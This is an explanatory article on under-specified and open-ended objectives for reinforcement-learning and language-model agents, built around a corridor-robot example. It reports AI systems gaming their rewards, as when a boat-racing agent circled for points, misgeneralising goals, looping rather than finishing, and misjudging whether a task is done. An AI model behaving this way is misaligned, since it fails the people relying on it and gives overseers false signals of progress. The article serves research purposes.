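# Under-specified goals and open-ended optimisation: objectives that tell an agent to keep going without saying toward what

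## Rewards, goals and stopping conditions

An AI system's objective is whatever directs it toward some results rather than others. It can be a number computed after each action, a collection of human judgements, or a sentence that a user types. An objective is under-specified when several conflicting rankings of outcomes fit it equally well. For example, "improve this essay" could mean making it shorter or longer. Open-ended optimisation is continued search for more or better results with no stated target, upper limit or stopping condition. The two often occur together, because a person who asks a system to keep going or keep improving usually has not said what counts as progress or what counts as finished.

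Much of the research on such objectives comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A growing part concerns language models that carry out tasks on their own. The example of one robot in a corridor is enough to explain most of the vocabulary.

### A robot in a corridor

The corridor is a row of five squares with a door beyond the fifth. The robot starts on the first square, and at each step it moves one square left, moves one square right or stays put. The program that controls it is the agent. The state is the square the robot stands on; in a richer example it would also include the battery charge and anything else that affects what happens next. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which gives each action a probability in each state. An untrained robot might pick at random, while a well-trained one moves right every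 time. After each step the agent receives a single number, the reward. Suppose the designer sets it at 10 for passing through the door and 0 for everything else.

Learning aims at the largest return, the sum of future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight out collects its 10 on the fifth step, for a return of 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. A robot that twice takes a step back gets out on the ninth step, for a return of about 4.3. With γ = 1, both returns are 10, and so is the return of a robot that wanders for an hour before leaving. A designer who wants speed can set γ below 1 or deduct a point for every step, but it is easy to forget to do either.

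The corridor task is episodic, meaning that it is split into separate attempts, or episodes. Each episode ends at the door, and someone then puts the robot back on the first square. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives the example of a thermostat that earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. If the thermostat runs without a break, its task is continuing, meaning that it has no last step. The thermostat still has a target, so a task can go on for ever and have a definite goal. Discounting also keeps the total reward in such tasks finite. A reward of 1 on every step for ever adds up to infinity if γ = 1, but to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10, if γ = 0.9.

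Theorists cover both kinds of task with one formula by treating the end of an episode as a move into an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where every reward is zero. The robot that walks straight out then receives 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 and zeros forever after, so its return is still 6.6. This convention fixes what finishing is worth compared with carrying on, which matters once a designer adds a survival bonus, a positive reward for each step the agent is still running.

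### From reward to behaviour

Policy-gradient methods use rewards to change the agent's policy directly. The agent runs its current policy several times, and the method compares each run's return with a baseline, often the average. If the robot makes two runs with returns of 6.6 and 4.3, the average is a little over 5.4. The method then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the actions of the first run slightly more probable in the squares where the robot took them, and those of the second run slightly less probable. Lambert writes the update as the direction in parameter space that makes an action more likely, multiplied by a score for how well things turned out. This assigns credit crudely. Seven of the nine moves in the slower run were to the right, and the simplest version of the method makes them less probable along with the two moves back. The good actions become more probable overall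 only after many runs. The calculation also contains no reference to doors, so the method reinforces any actions that precede an above-average return.

A designer can write the corridor's reward by hand, but nobody has a formula for a good answer to a question about divorce law. For such cases developers train a reward model. People pick the answer they prefer from two responses to the same prompt. The reward model, a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, learns to score the chosen answer higher. Under the standard assumption, the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers the first answer. A gap of 0 means 50%, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Lambert points out that only the gap matters. Scores of 3 and 1 fit the human choices as well as 103 and 101, so a reward model has no natural zero. In the next stage, the language model being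 trained writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient method makes high-scoring text more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. Each answer counts as one action that completes an episode, so developers usually set γ = 1.

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop, and it need not learn anything while it works. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model a prompt that contains instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model sends a message, which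 returns control to the user. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the same loop to a machine, with navigation and manipulation as tools. The model makes exactly one tool call per turn, and a reply without a call ends the task. A corridor robot built this way would receive no rewards while it ran. Its user's instruction and the habits the model acquired in training would guide its behaviour.

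### Rewards and the goals of trained agents

Calling reward the agent's goal, as many textbooks do, becomes a problem when the agent meets a situation that training did not cover. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, therefore separate the training objective, which is to maximise reward, from any goal that the trained policy has come to hold. On their definition, a policy holds a goal if it represents outcomes that its behaviour could influence, represents predictions about which plans lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will bring about some favoured set of outcomes. This standard is demanding, and in 2022 they considered it an open question how far existing networks met it.

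The corridor example shows that the same reward can lead to different goals. If the door is at the right-hand end throughout training, a policy of heading for the door and a policy of heading right earn identical rewards, so training does not favour either one. If the door is then moved to the left-hand end, the second policy takes the robot to a blank wall. Ngo and colleagues describe a real case from Di Langosco and others, who rewarded a policy for collecting keys and using them to open boxes. In training, boxes outnumbered keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the policy kept competently collecting keys, even though most were now useless. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though the training reward was correct. The behaviour alone does not show that the policy met the three conditions,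 because a simple key-collecting habit would look much the same.

Keys were worth having because they opened boxes, which makes collecting them an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. If the corridor robot's final goal is to be outside, then charging its battery is instrumental, and the robot would stop visiting the charger once a full battery no longer helped it get out. In the key experiment, something useful only as a means seems to have taken the place of the end. (A final goal has nothing to do with the state that ends an episode. An agent that keeps a room at 70°F for ever has a final goal and no final state.)

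### The three parts of a complete goal

A complete goal settles which outcomes are better than which, what the agent must not sacrifice to get them, and when it should stop.

With 10 points at the door and a γ of 0.9, the agent in the corridor scores higher for leaving than for staying, and higher for leaving early than for leaving late. It is harder to write a reward that ranks outcomes as intended in a more complex environment. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose designers wanted a red block stacked on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. This is an example of specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its author did not intend.

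In the second part, a painter's ladder stands on the third square, and the robot can get round it by making two extra moves. Going round brings a return of 5.3. Driving straight through brings 6.6, because the reward does not depend on what happens to the ladder. Suppose the designer now deducts 2 points for a collision. The return from driving through falls to about 4.8, and going round becomes the better policy. But a large enough prize can outweigh the deduction. If the prize at the door rises from 10 to 100, driving through is again the better policy, by about 64 to 53. If the designer meant that the robot must never hit the ladder, either the penalty has to grow with the prize or the rule has to be separate from the reward, as a limit on which actions the robot may take.

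The third part is a stopping condition, a stated test that tells the agent its work is finished or must end. Passing through the door is one, but if the door is locked, the test never succeeds, and the robot needs a second one, such as a limit on the number of steps. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, a position paper on how people write tasks for coding agents, asks for named end states: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled, and out of budget. Macedo adds that an error or a spent budget must never count as success, and observes that a goal with a reliable check is its own stopping rule, whereas "write a Nobel-worthy novel" offers no repeatable check. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to its coding agent, gives an example with both kinds of stopping condition, in which the agent tries to raise a web page's score on Lighthouse, an automated test of page quality,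 to 90 or above, but stops after five tries even if it falls short.

When nobody writes a test for whether the task is done, something else ends the run. According to *AgentLoop* (2026), existing agents commonly stop at a fixed budget, at the boundary of a predefined workflow, or when the model judges that it is done. The model's judgment depends on how well it understands its own progress, which *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) measured on simulated customer-service tasks. In one run, the task required a connection speed of at least 200 megabits per second, but the model ended the run with the measured speed at 27.5.

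Wang and colleagues also had models label each message to the customer with the stage the task had reached. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right in at least 87% of checks before they had changed anything and after the task was complete, but in fewer than 12% of checks in between. The newer GPT-6 Astra was right at every mid-task check, once the researchers set aside a formatting fault, but in only 48% of checks after completion, and each time it was wrong there it named an earlier stage. Some of those errors may come from how the model read the label, since a task could count as complete when the agent had passed the customer to a human with the problem still unsolved. Even so, a harness that relied on these labels alone would stop some jobs early and prolong others that were already done. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) calls the extreme case an infinite agentic loop, in which the agent's own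 outputs or tool results keep triggering costly actions and no effective limit applies.

If the designer removes the 10 points at the door and tells the robot only to keep going, the reward might become 1 point for every step, whatever the robot does. A robot that paces between the first two squares forever then earns a return of 10 at γ = 0.9, as does one that stands still with its motors on or one that rams the ladder every few seconds. Because these returns are equal, a policy-gradient method cannot use them to favour one behaviour over another. The robot's eventual behaviour will depend more on its starting policy and chance than on anything the designer wrote. The instruction also contains no stopping test, so the run continues until the battery runs out or someone switches the robot off.

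A person told to "keep going" in the same corridor would probably walk to the door, assuming the speaker wanted them to get somewhere. A language model, having learned from a great deal of human writing, may well make the same guess. But the speaker might have wanted a patrol, for example, and the instruction doesn't specify which.

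## What it means for a goal to be under-specified

The instruction "keep going" is under-specified because an agent could follow it either by leaving through the door or by patrolling the corridor. An agent may get feedback about its objective from rewards, human judgements, demonstrations or an instruction. Papers on inferring rewards from behaviour, such as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), call the set of all reward functions that could have produced all the feedback the feasible set. An objective is under-specified in a given environment if some policy that is best under one reward function in this set is not best under another.

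A large feasible set does no harm if the same behaviour is optimal under every reward function in it. Ten points at the door and twenty points at the door are different reward functions, but the robot should walk straight out under both. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) therefore examines which reward functions a given source of data leaves open and whether the intended use can tolerate that ambiguity. The analysis assumes unlimited data throughout. Under-specification in this sense differs from a shortage of data, because more of the same feedback would not rule out any more reward functions.

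Whether a goal is under-specified also depends on whether the feedback is the objective or only evidence of it. A reward of 1 point for every step is a complete objective if taken literally, since it ranks every way of staying in the corridor equally. But if the reward is only a clue to what the designer wants, almost everything about the goal is still open.

### Three rewards that agree in training

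Suppose the robot now works in a three-by-three room of squares and starts at the bottom left. At each step it moves to a neighbouring square or parks, which ends the episode. In every training episode, a blue mat lies in the top right corner and a lamp hangs above it. One reward function gives 10 points for parking in the top right corner, a second gives the same for parking on the mat, and a third for parking under the lamp. During training these are all the same square, so the three functions give identical rewards for anything the robot does. The best policy makes four moves and parks on the fifth step, for a return of 6.6 (with γ = 0.9, as before).

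Then someone moves the mat to the bottom right and the lamp to the top left. Each is now two moves from the start, and the returns come apart:

| Where the robot parks | 10 for the corner | 10 for the mat | 10 for the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right corner | 6.6 | 0 | 0 |
| On the mat | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Under the lamp | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

A million more episodes in the original room would not show whether the reward was for parking on the mat, under the lamp or in the corner. Two episodes in the rearranged room would be enough, with the robot parking on the mat in one and under the lamp in the other. If neither earned a reward, the reward was for the corner. Without such episodes, what the trained robot does depends on chance and on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies, such as a tendency to learn colours more easily than positions.

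In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how many informative episodes a real learning algorithm needs. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, and the researchers varied the share of mazes in which it was elsewhere. Under standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until that share reached about 10%. The figure was similar in a version of the keys-and-boxes task, but 1% was enough in a third task, where the cheese was usually on a dish.

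By the definition above, a single maze with the cheese elsewhere removes "go to the corner" from the feasible set, but in practice that may be too little feedback to correct the mouse. If such mazes are rare, always going to the corner loses very little average reward, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training which stops slightly short of the optimum can leave the error in place. Methods that repeatedly train on the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return did better, and in the corner task they all coped when 1% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere.

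### Mis-specified goals, misgeneralised goals and sparse rewards

A mis-specified objective gives a definite but wrong ranking of outcomes. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players. The scoring unambiguously ranked circling above finishing, so a better optimiser would have circled more efficiently. In the example of the mat and the lamp, by contrast, a better optimiser could end up in any of three places.

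Goal misgeneralisation occurs in a trained policy, often because the feedback was under-specified. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a three-dimensional world that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost some for each wrong one. In training, an "expert" bot that knew the order often accompanied the agent for part of the episode, and the agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it round the obstacles just as skilfully and kept accumulating negative reward. It did much worse than an agent acting at random, even though its own past rewards were among its inputs.

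The rewards in this experiment were always correct, which Shah and colleagues give as the difference from specification gaming. But the rewards did not distinguish "visit the spheres in the right order" from "follow the partner", because the partner was never wrong in training. An agent trained on the same feedback could have learned the right goal. The feedback would have been just as under-specified, but nobody would have noticed. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. They count that as a loss of ability because the agent no longer pursued any goal competently.

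A sparse reward, such as the 10 points at the end of the corridor, is correct and definite but rarely arrives. If the corridor had 500 squares, a robot moving at random would need hundreds of thousands of steps on average to reach the door, and every reward before that would be zero. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) repeats an older distinction between using reward to define the task and using it to lay a trail of "bread crumbs" that makes the task easier to learn. A sparse reward does only the first. The zeros collected so far are consistent with many goals, but in this case more experience shows which goal is meant, because the robot eventually finds the door.

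### Cases that are hard to classify

To apply these categories, somebody must be able to inspect the feedback and check whether it was right. Outsiders could not do this for InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences. The model was meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. If the training data contained few harmful requests, the goal "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as the intended goal did, and the feedback was under-specified. But the people rating the answers had instructions to put helpfulness first and may have rewarded answers like this one, which would make the feedback wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters had disagreed with one another. Shah and colleagues do not decide between these explanations.

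In the Monster Gridworld, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster hits it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes after most of the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. Shields had never earned a reward, so the training data contained enough information to distinguish collecting them from the intended goal. As in the mazes with rare stray cheese, the agent still learned the wrong goal, as it might have from incomplete feedback. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved as intended.

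Another of their agents earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer were left. It learned continuously, with no division between training and use. While it was still slow at chopping, every improvement earned it more reward, so its experience fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". It cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to spare some. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation, but one could equally describe it as ordinary learning from a correct reward, where the evidence against fast chopping came late.

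The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and near relatives of reward hacking. Grouping them makes sense in a survey of bad outcomes, but it obscures the fact that they need different fixes. A wrong reward has to be corrected, while an under-specified one needs examples that distinguish between the remaining candidate goals.

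### Which rewards the data can settle

A reward function is identifiable from some kind of data if enough of that data would single it out. Much of what is known about this comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and infers the reward that the behaviour was meant to maximise. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pointed out that a large set of rewards fits any observed policy. One of them is zero everywhere, which gives every policy a return of zero and so makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule excludes the all-zero reward and gives a definite answer, but it is a convention for choosing among rewards that fit the evidence equally well.

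The problem remains even if we assume that people make mistakes. In a common model, people choose better actions more often, but not always. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that, under this model, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability can be explained by some reward, even if the person had quite different aims.

The best-understood ambiguity is called potential shaping. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, with zero for states that end the episode. Then change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

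new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When these terms are added up along an episode, every potential cancels except the one at the start, because each of the others is added once and subtracted once. In the five-square corridor, let the potential be the number of the square. The reward is now 0.8 for moving right from the first square, -0.3 for standing still on the third, and 5 instead of 10 for going through the door. The straight walk's return falls from 6.6 to 5.6, and that of the run with two backward steps falls from 4.3 to 3.3. Every policy's return falls by exactly 1 point, so the ranking stays the same, even though the new reward seems to be for making progress and the original was only for getting out.

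Skalse and colleagues worked out what different kinds of data leave open even when the supply is unlimited. Leaving aside steps that the agent can never take, their main results are:

| Data | What it can never reveal |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | How much worse the other actions are |
| Demonstrations by an expert who makes costly mistakes less often | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
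| Exact returns, or error-prone comparisons, of complete episodes | Some forms of potential shaping |
| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | How large the differences in reward are |
| Error-prone comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Nothing further |

Error-prone comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. People confuse two options more often when the options are close in value, so the error rate measures the gap in value between them. This works only if people err exactly as the model assumes, which Skalse and colleagues consider unlikely.

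Most of this ambiguity is harmless while the agent stays in the environment where the data came from, but it can cause problems when the environment changes. Suppose a slippery floor carries the robot to the left or right square with equal probability whenever it moves forward, and its behaviour shows that the move is worth 5 on average. The left square may be worth 10 and the right one 0, or the other way round. If someone dries the floor and the robot now always lands on the left, the move is worth either 10 or 0, and the old data don't show which. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's results change, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can give that action any value. The proof assumes rewards that depend on where a step ends up, as in this example. Data from several environments helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026)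 reports a 2022 proof that a learned reward will transfer if the training environments respond to actions in sufficiently different ways, even when the reward is not fully determined.

### Identifiability results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly confirmed these limits and found them in new settings. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result on potential shaping from finite sets of states and actions to general ones. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how people choose routes and activities, warns that adding the same number to every reward can change the best policy if the agent's choices affect how long an episode lasts. The constant then rewards the agent for continuing or for stopping, depending on its sign, whereas it has no effect on the best policy if all episodes have the same length.

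According to *ResponseRank* (2025), scores from the reward models used to train language models are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. If people have compared poems only with poems and programs only with programs, the difference between a poem's score and a program's score is meaningless.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) addresses a deeper difficulty, which is that people's choices also reflect what they notice and what they pick by default. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time. Under the standard model, this means A is better by about 0.85 on the model's reward scale. But the same 70% would result if B were better by 1 and people had a habit, worth 1.85 on that scale, of choosing the longer answer, which happened to be A. The paper proves that suitable defaults can make any set of rewards fit the choices, so without some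 limit on what the defaults can be, neither a larger model nor more comparisons will recover what people would prefer on reflection.

Collecting a different kind of judgement can help when collecting more of the same kind would not. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that estimate both how good an answer is and how much opinions of it vary. Comparisons between answers are not enough to determine these two quantities, but adding judgements of whether each answer meets two fixed levels of quality determines both.

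Even full knowledge of an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get the best average outcome. The AI has correctly learned the treatments' effects for its current patients, then meets patients whose second drug fixes their blood pressure. The paper constructs two models of cause and effect that agree on all the earlier data but differ for the new patients. One model gives the first treatment a 20% chance of a good outcome and the second 80%, while the other gives the first 80% and the second 40%. An observer who knew the goal and had watched every past decision still could not tell which treatment the AI would choose.

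### The reward hypothesis and its limits

So far we have assumed that the intended goal is some reward function. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, put this forward as the reward hypothesis, which holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest treating reward as a notation. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they encode the same preferences. On this view, the hypothesis is a claim about which preferences can be written as reward functions.

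*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies which goals can be expressed by a Markov reward, one that depends only on the agent's latest step. It treats a goal as a ranking of possible histories and of gambles between them, and proves that a Markov reward can express the goal exactly when the ranking meets five conditions. Four come from the classical theory of rational choice. Completeness requires that every pair be ranked, with ties allowed. Transitivity forbids cycles. Independence requires that a preference for A over B survive when both are mixed in equal proportion with the same third option. Continuity requires that if A beats B and B beats C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiply the difference in their value by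 a discount factor, which may depend on the step but not on the histories.

Goals with side constraints can fail both independence and continuity. The painter's ladder in the corridor shows how continuity fails. Suppose the robot should get out but must never risk hitting the ladder. Going round the ladder is better than standing still, which is better than hitting it. Continuity would require some gamble between going round the ladder and hitting it to be exactly as good as standing still. But any gamble with a chance of a collision breaks the rule, so it is worse than standing still. This is why a fixed penalty could not express the rule in the corridor, where a large enough prize always outweighed the penalty.

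If the rule is relaxed to allow collisions in up to half of all runs, always going round (return 5.3) is acceptable and always driving through (return 6.6) isn't, so going round is preferred. When each policy is mixed half and half with going round, the first mixture still returns 5.3. The second hits the ladder in exactly half of runs, which the rule allows, and returns about 5.9, so it is now preferred. This reversal violates the independence axiom. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies the same reasoning to living things, whose drives often set a minimum to be met.

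A Markov reward cannot express some other goals because it has no memory. Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Their simpler example can be recast as a delivery route on which a robot passes two junctions and must turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. A Markov reward scores each turn separately, and the routes left-right and right-left together contain the same four turns as left-left and right-right. The two pairs therefore have the same total score, so the two acceptable routes cannot both score higher than the two unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer chooses. If the robot's state also records its first turn, a Markov reward can express the goal.

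These failures also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments and found that, in nearly all the settings they tried, no Markov reward could express some of these sets. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task in a known environment or determines that none exists. The designer must know the environment because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

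Completeness is the condition that bears most directly on under-specified goals. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being indifferent between two outcomes from having no preference at all, as someone might have none between justice and mercy. Only indifference satisfies completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must do without goals whose values cannot be compared. The feasible-set definition also assumes that the designer has a complete ranking, and that the feedback shows only part of it. Better data, or a question to the designer, could then supply the rest. But a person who tells a robot to keep going may never have chosen between the door and the patrol. In that case the data cannot reveal a complete ranking, because none exists, and whoever writes the reward function makes the choice for the first time.

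## Rewards for continuing: why an agent may avoid finishing

One obvious way to reward a robot for continuing is to give it a survival bonus. If the robot should also leave at some point, the designer adds a reward for leaving, which then competes with the bonus.

Suppose the robot is already at the door. Every further step inside pays c, while the step through the door pays B and ends the episode. Leaving now returns B. Staying for ever returns c/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of a constant reward. So the robot should leave only if

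B > c/(1 − γ)

With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the prize B must exceed 100 for leaving at once to beat staying for good. A robot that waits k steps and then leaves receives (1 − γᵏ) × c/(1 − γ) + γᵏ × B. This is a weighted average of the returns from staying for good and leaving at once, so delaying the exit cannot beat the better of the two.

In the five-square corridor, with 10 points at the door, γ = 0.9 and a survival bonus of 1 per step, walking straight out and pacing for ever are each worth 10. If γ rises to 0.99, pacing is worth 100 and walking out only about 13.5. Designers raise γ to make an agent plan further ahead, but this also makes finishing less attractive. At γ = 1 with no time limit, no finite prize is large enough to make walking out the better choice. With a time limit, an agent that can observe the time will wait until the last step to leave. If the limit is 100 steps and the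 prize is 50, walking straight out returns 54, while leaving on the hundredth step returns 149.

All of this depends on the convention that the absorbing state gives no reward. If it also gave 1 per step, the robot would collect the bonus whether it stayed or left, and any prize above 1 would make it leave.

### Survival bias in learned rewards

A reward that never falls below zero acts as a survival bonus, even if nobody intended it to. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) identified this problem in adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. A second network, the discriminator, takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent gets a higher reward for actions with a higher D. One common formula is −log(1 −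 D), which is zero when D is zero and positive otherwise.

The example has three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from start to middle to goal. A looping agent goes to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal. The expert never moves back, so that move earns a reward of about 0. The move from start to middle makes up half of each agent's moves, so D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.30 (using base-10 logarithms). The move from middle to goal makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the looping agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 0.48. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77 and the looping route 1.06. The expert's route would have the higher return only if the reward for the first move were less than about 2% of the reward for the last, and here it is 63%.

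Training the discriminator further as the agent loops more does not fix this, because the move from start to middle still makes up half of the agent's moves and so still earns 0.30.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derived a more general condition. They assume a perfect discriminator that pays R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. The expert finishes in p steps. A second agent copies the first p − 1 of them and then alternates for ever between a wrong action and an expert action that undoes it. Up to that point the two have earned the same. The expert then earns one more R, while the looping agent earns 0, R, 0, R and so on, which is worth γR + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²). Looping is at least as good if

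γ/(1 − γ²) ≥ 1, or equivalently γ² + γ ≥ 1

The loop is worth at least as much as the final step once the discount factor γ reaches (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, however long the expert's path is. At γ = 0.99, a standard setting, it is worth almost 50 times as much.

Jena and colleagues then trained agents in five small grid worlds, with 1,000 demonstrations for each. With the always-positive reward, the agents completed the task in 3% of test runs in an empty room and never in the other four worlds. Their episodes ran until the time limit. Kostrikov and colleagues saw a similar failure with a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a block or push one block next to another. The agent learned neither task from 600 human demonstrations.

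The same bias helps when the task is to stay upright. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, so a constant positive reward makes staying upright the best policy. Kostrikov and colleagues gave its agent an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything, which meant each step earned the same positive reward. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score without using any demonstrations. In the corridor, a constant reward could not distinguish between behaviours because nothing the robot did ended the run.

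Survival bias may be less of a problem in practice than the theory suggests. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) tested eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks and found that −log(1 − D) came within about 10% of the expert's score, or beat it, on every task. However, in most of these tasks, either ending early meant falling or the agent could not end the episode at all, so the results provide little evidence about tasks that an agent should finish quickly.

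### Termination bias

A reward of log D is never positive, so it penalises the agent for every step. The inequality then reverses, and an agent may prefer any available ending to a long route to the right one, a problem called termination bias. Suppose the corridor robot loses 3 points for each step before the episode ends, with γ = 0.9 and 10 points at the door as before. Walking out returns about −3.8. If falling into an open stairwell beside the first square ends the episode with a reward of 0, falling is the better policy.

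Three of the grid worlds that Jena and colleagues used have endings of this kind. In one, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In another, the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode either way. In the third, touching lava ends the episode. Their success rates were:

| Reward | Empty room | Key and locked door | Four doors | Red door, then blue | Lava |
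|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D, always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D with an untrained discriminator | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| log D − log(1 − D), either sign | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |

The row for the untrained discriminator shows the effect of the bias alone. A constant penalty was enough to solve the empty room, where reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. With four doors, the agent went to the nearest one, which was sometimes red. It never opened the red door before the blue one. Training the discriminator corrected most of this, but the always-negative reward still failed in 7% to 17% of runs in the three worlds with bad endings.

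Jena and colleagues recommend the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for expert-like actions and negative for others. If a wrong action earns a reward of −R instead of 0, the looping agent's later rewards are −R, R, −R and so on. Their discounted sum is negative for any γ below 1, so looping is always worse than finishing. But Wang found that agents trained on this supposedly neutral reward with one common learning algorithm scored close to zero on Hopper and two other walking robots. Kostrikov and colleagues had already suggested a reason: an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so its early rewards are mostly negative, and it learns to end the episode before it learns anything else.

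Wang's results for log D fit this explanation. With log D, the agent matched the expert fairly well only on HalfCheetah and Reacher, where it can't end an episode early. It scored almost nothing on tasks where it could end the episode by falling over.

### Reward cycles and potential shaping

An agent can also avoid finishing when the designer pays it for progress. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. They added rewards for moving towards the goal, and the agent learned to ride in a loop, because it could collect those rewards again on every lap. This is a reward cycle, a sequence of states that brings the agent back to where it started with a net gain. (The targets that kept reappearing in the boat race created another.)

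The corridor robot would do the same if it earned 1 point for each step towards the door and lost nothing for stepping back. Pacing between the first two squares would earn it 1 point every other step, for a return of about 50 at γ = 0.99. Walking out would still give a return of only about 13.5.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to extra rewards that do not come from a potential function. The potential shaping described earlier avoids these bugs by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. With γ = 1, the extra reward is the change in potential, so it adds up to zero round any loop. A robot that gains extra reward by approaching the door loses the same amount when it returns to where it started.

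For γ below 1, the extra rewards in an episode that ends add up to −Φ(s₀), as in the earlier corridor example. In a run that has not ended, those from the first n steps add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the robot never finishes, γⁿ shrinks towards zero and this total also approaches −Φ(s₀), provided the potentials are bounded. The total is therefore the same for looping and finishing, so which is better depends only on the original reward.

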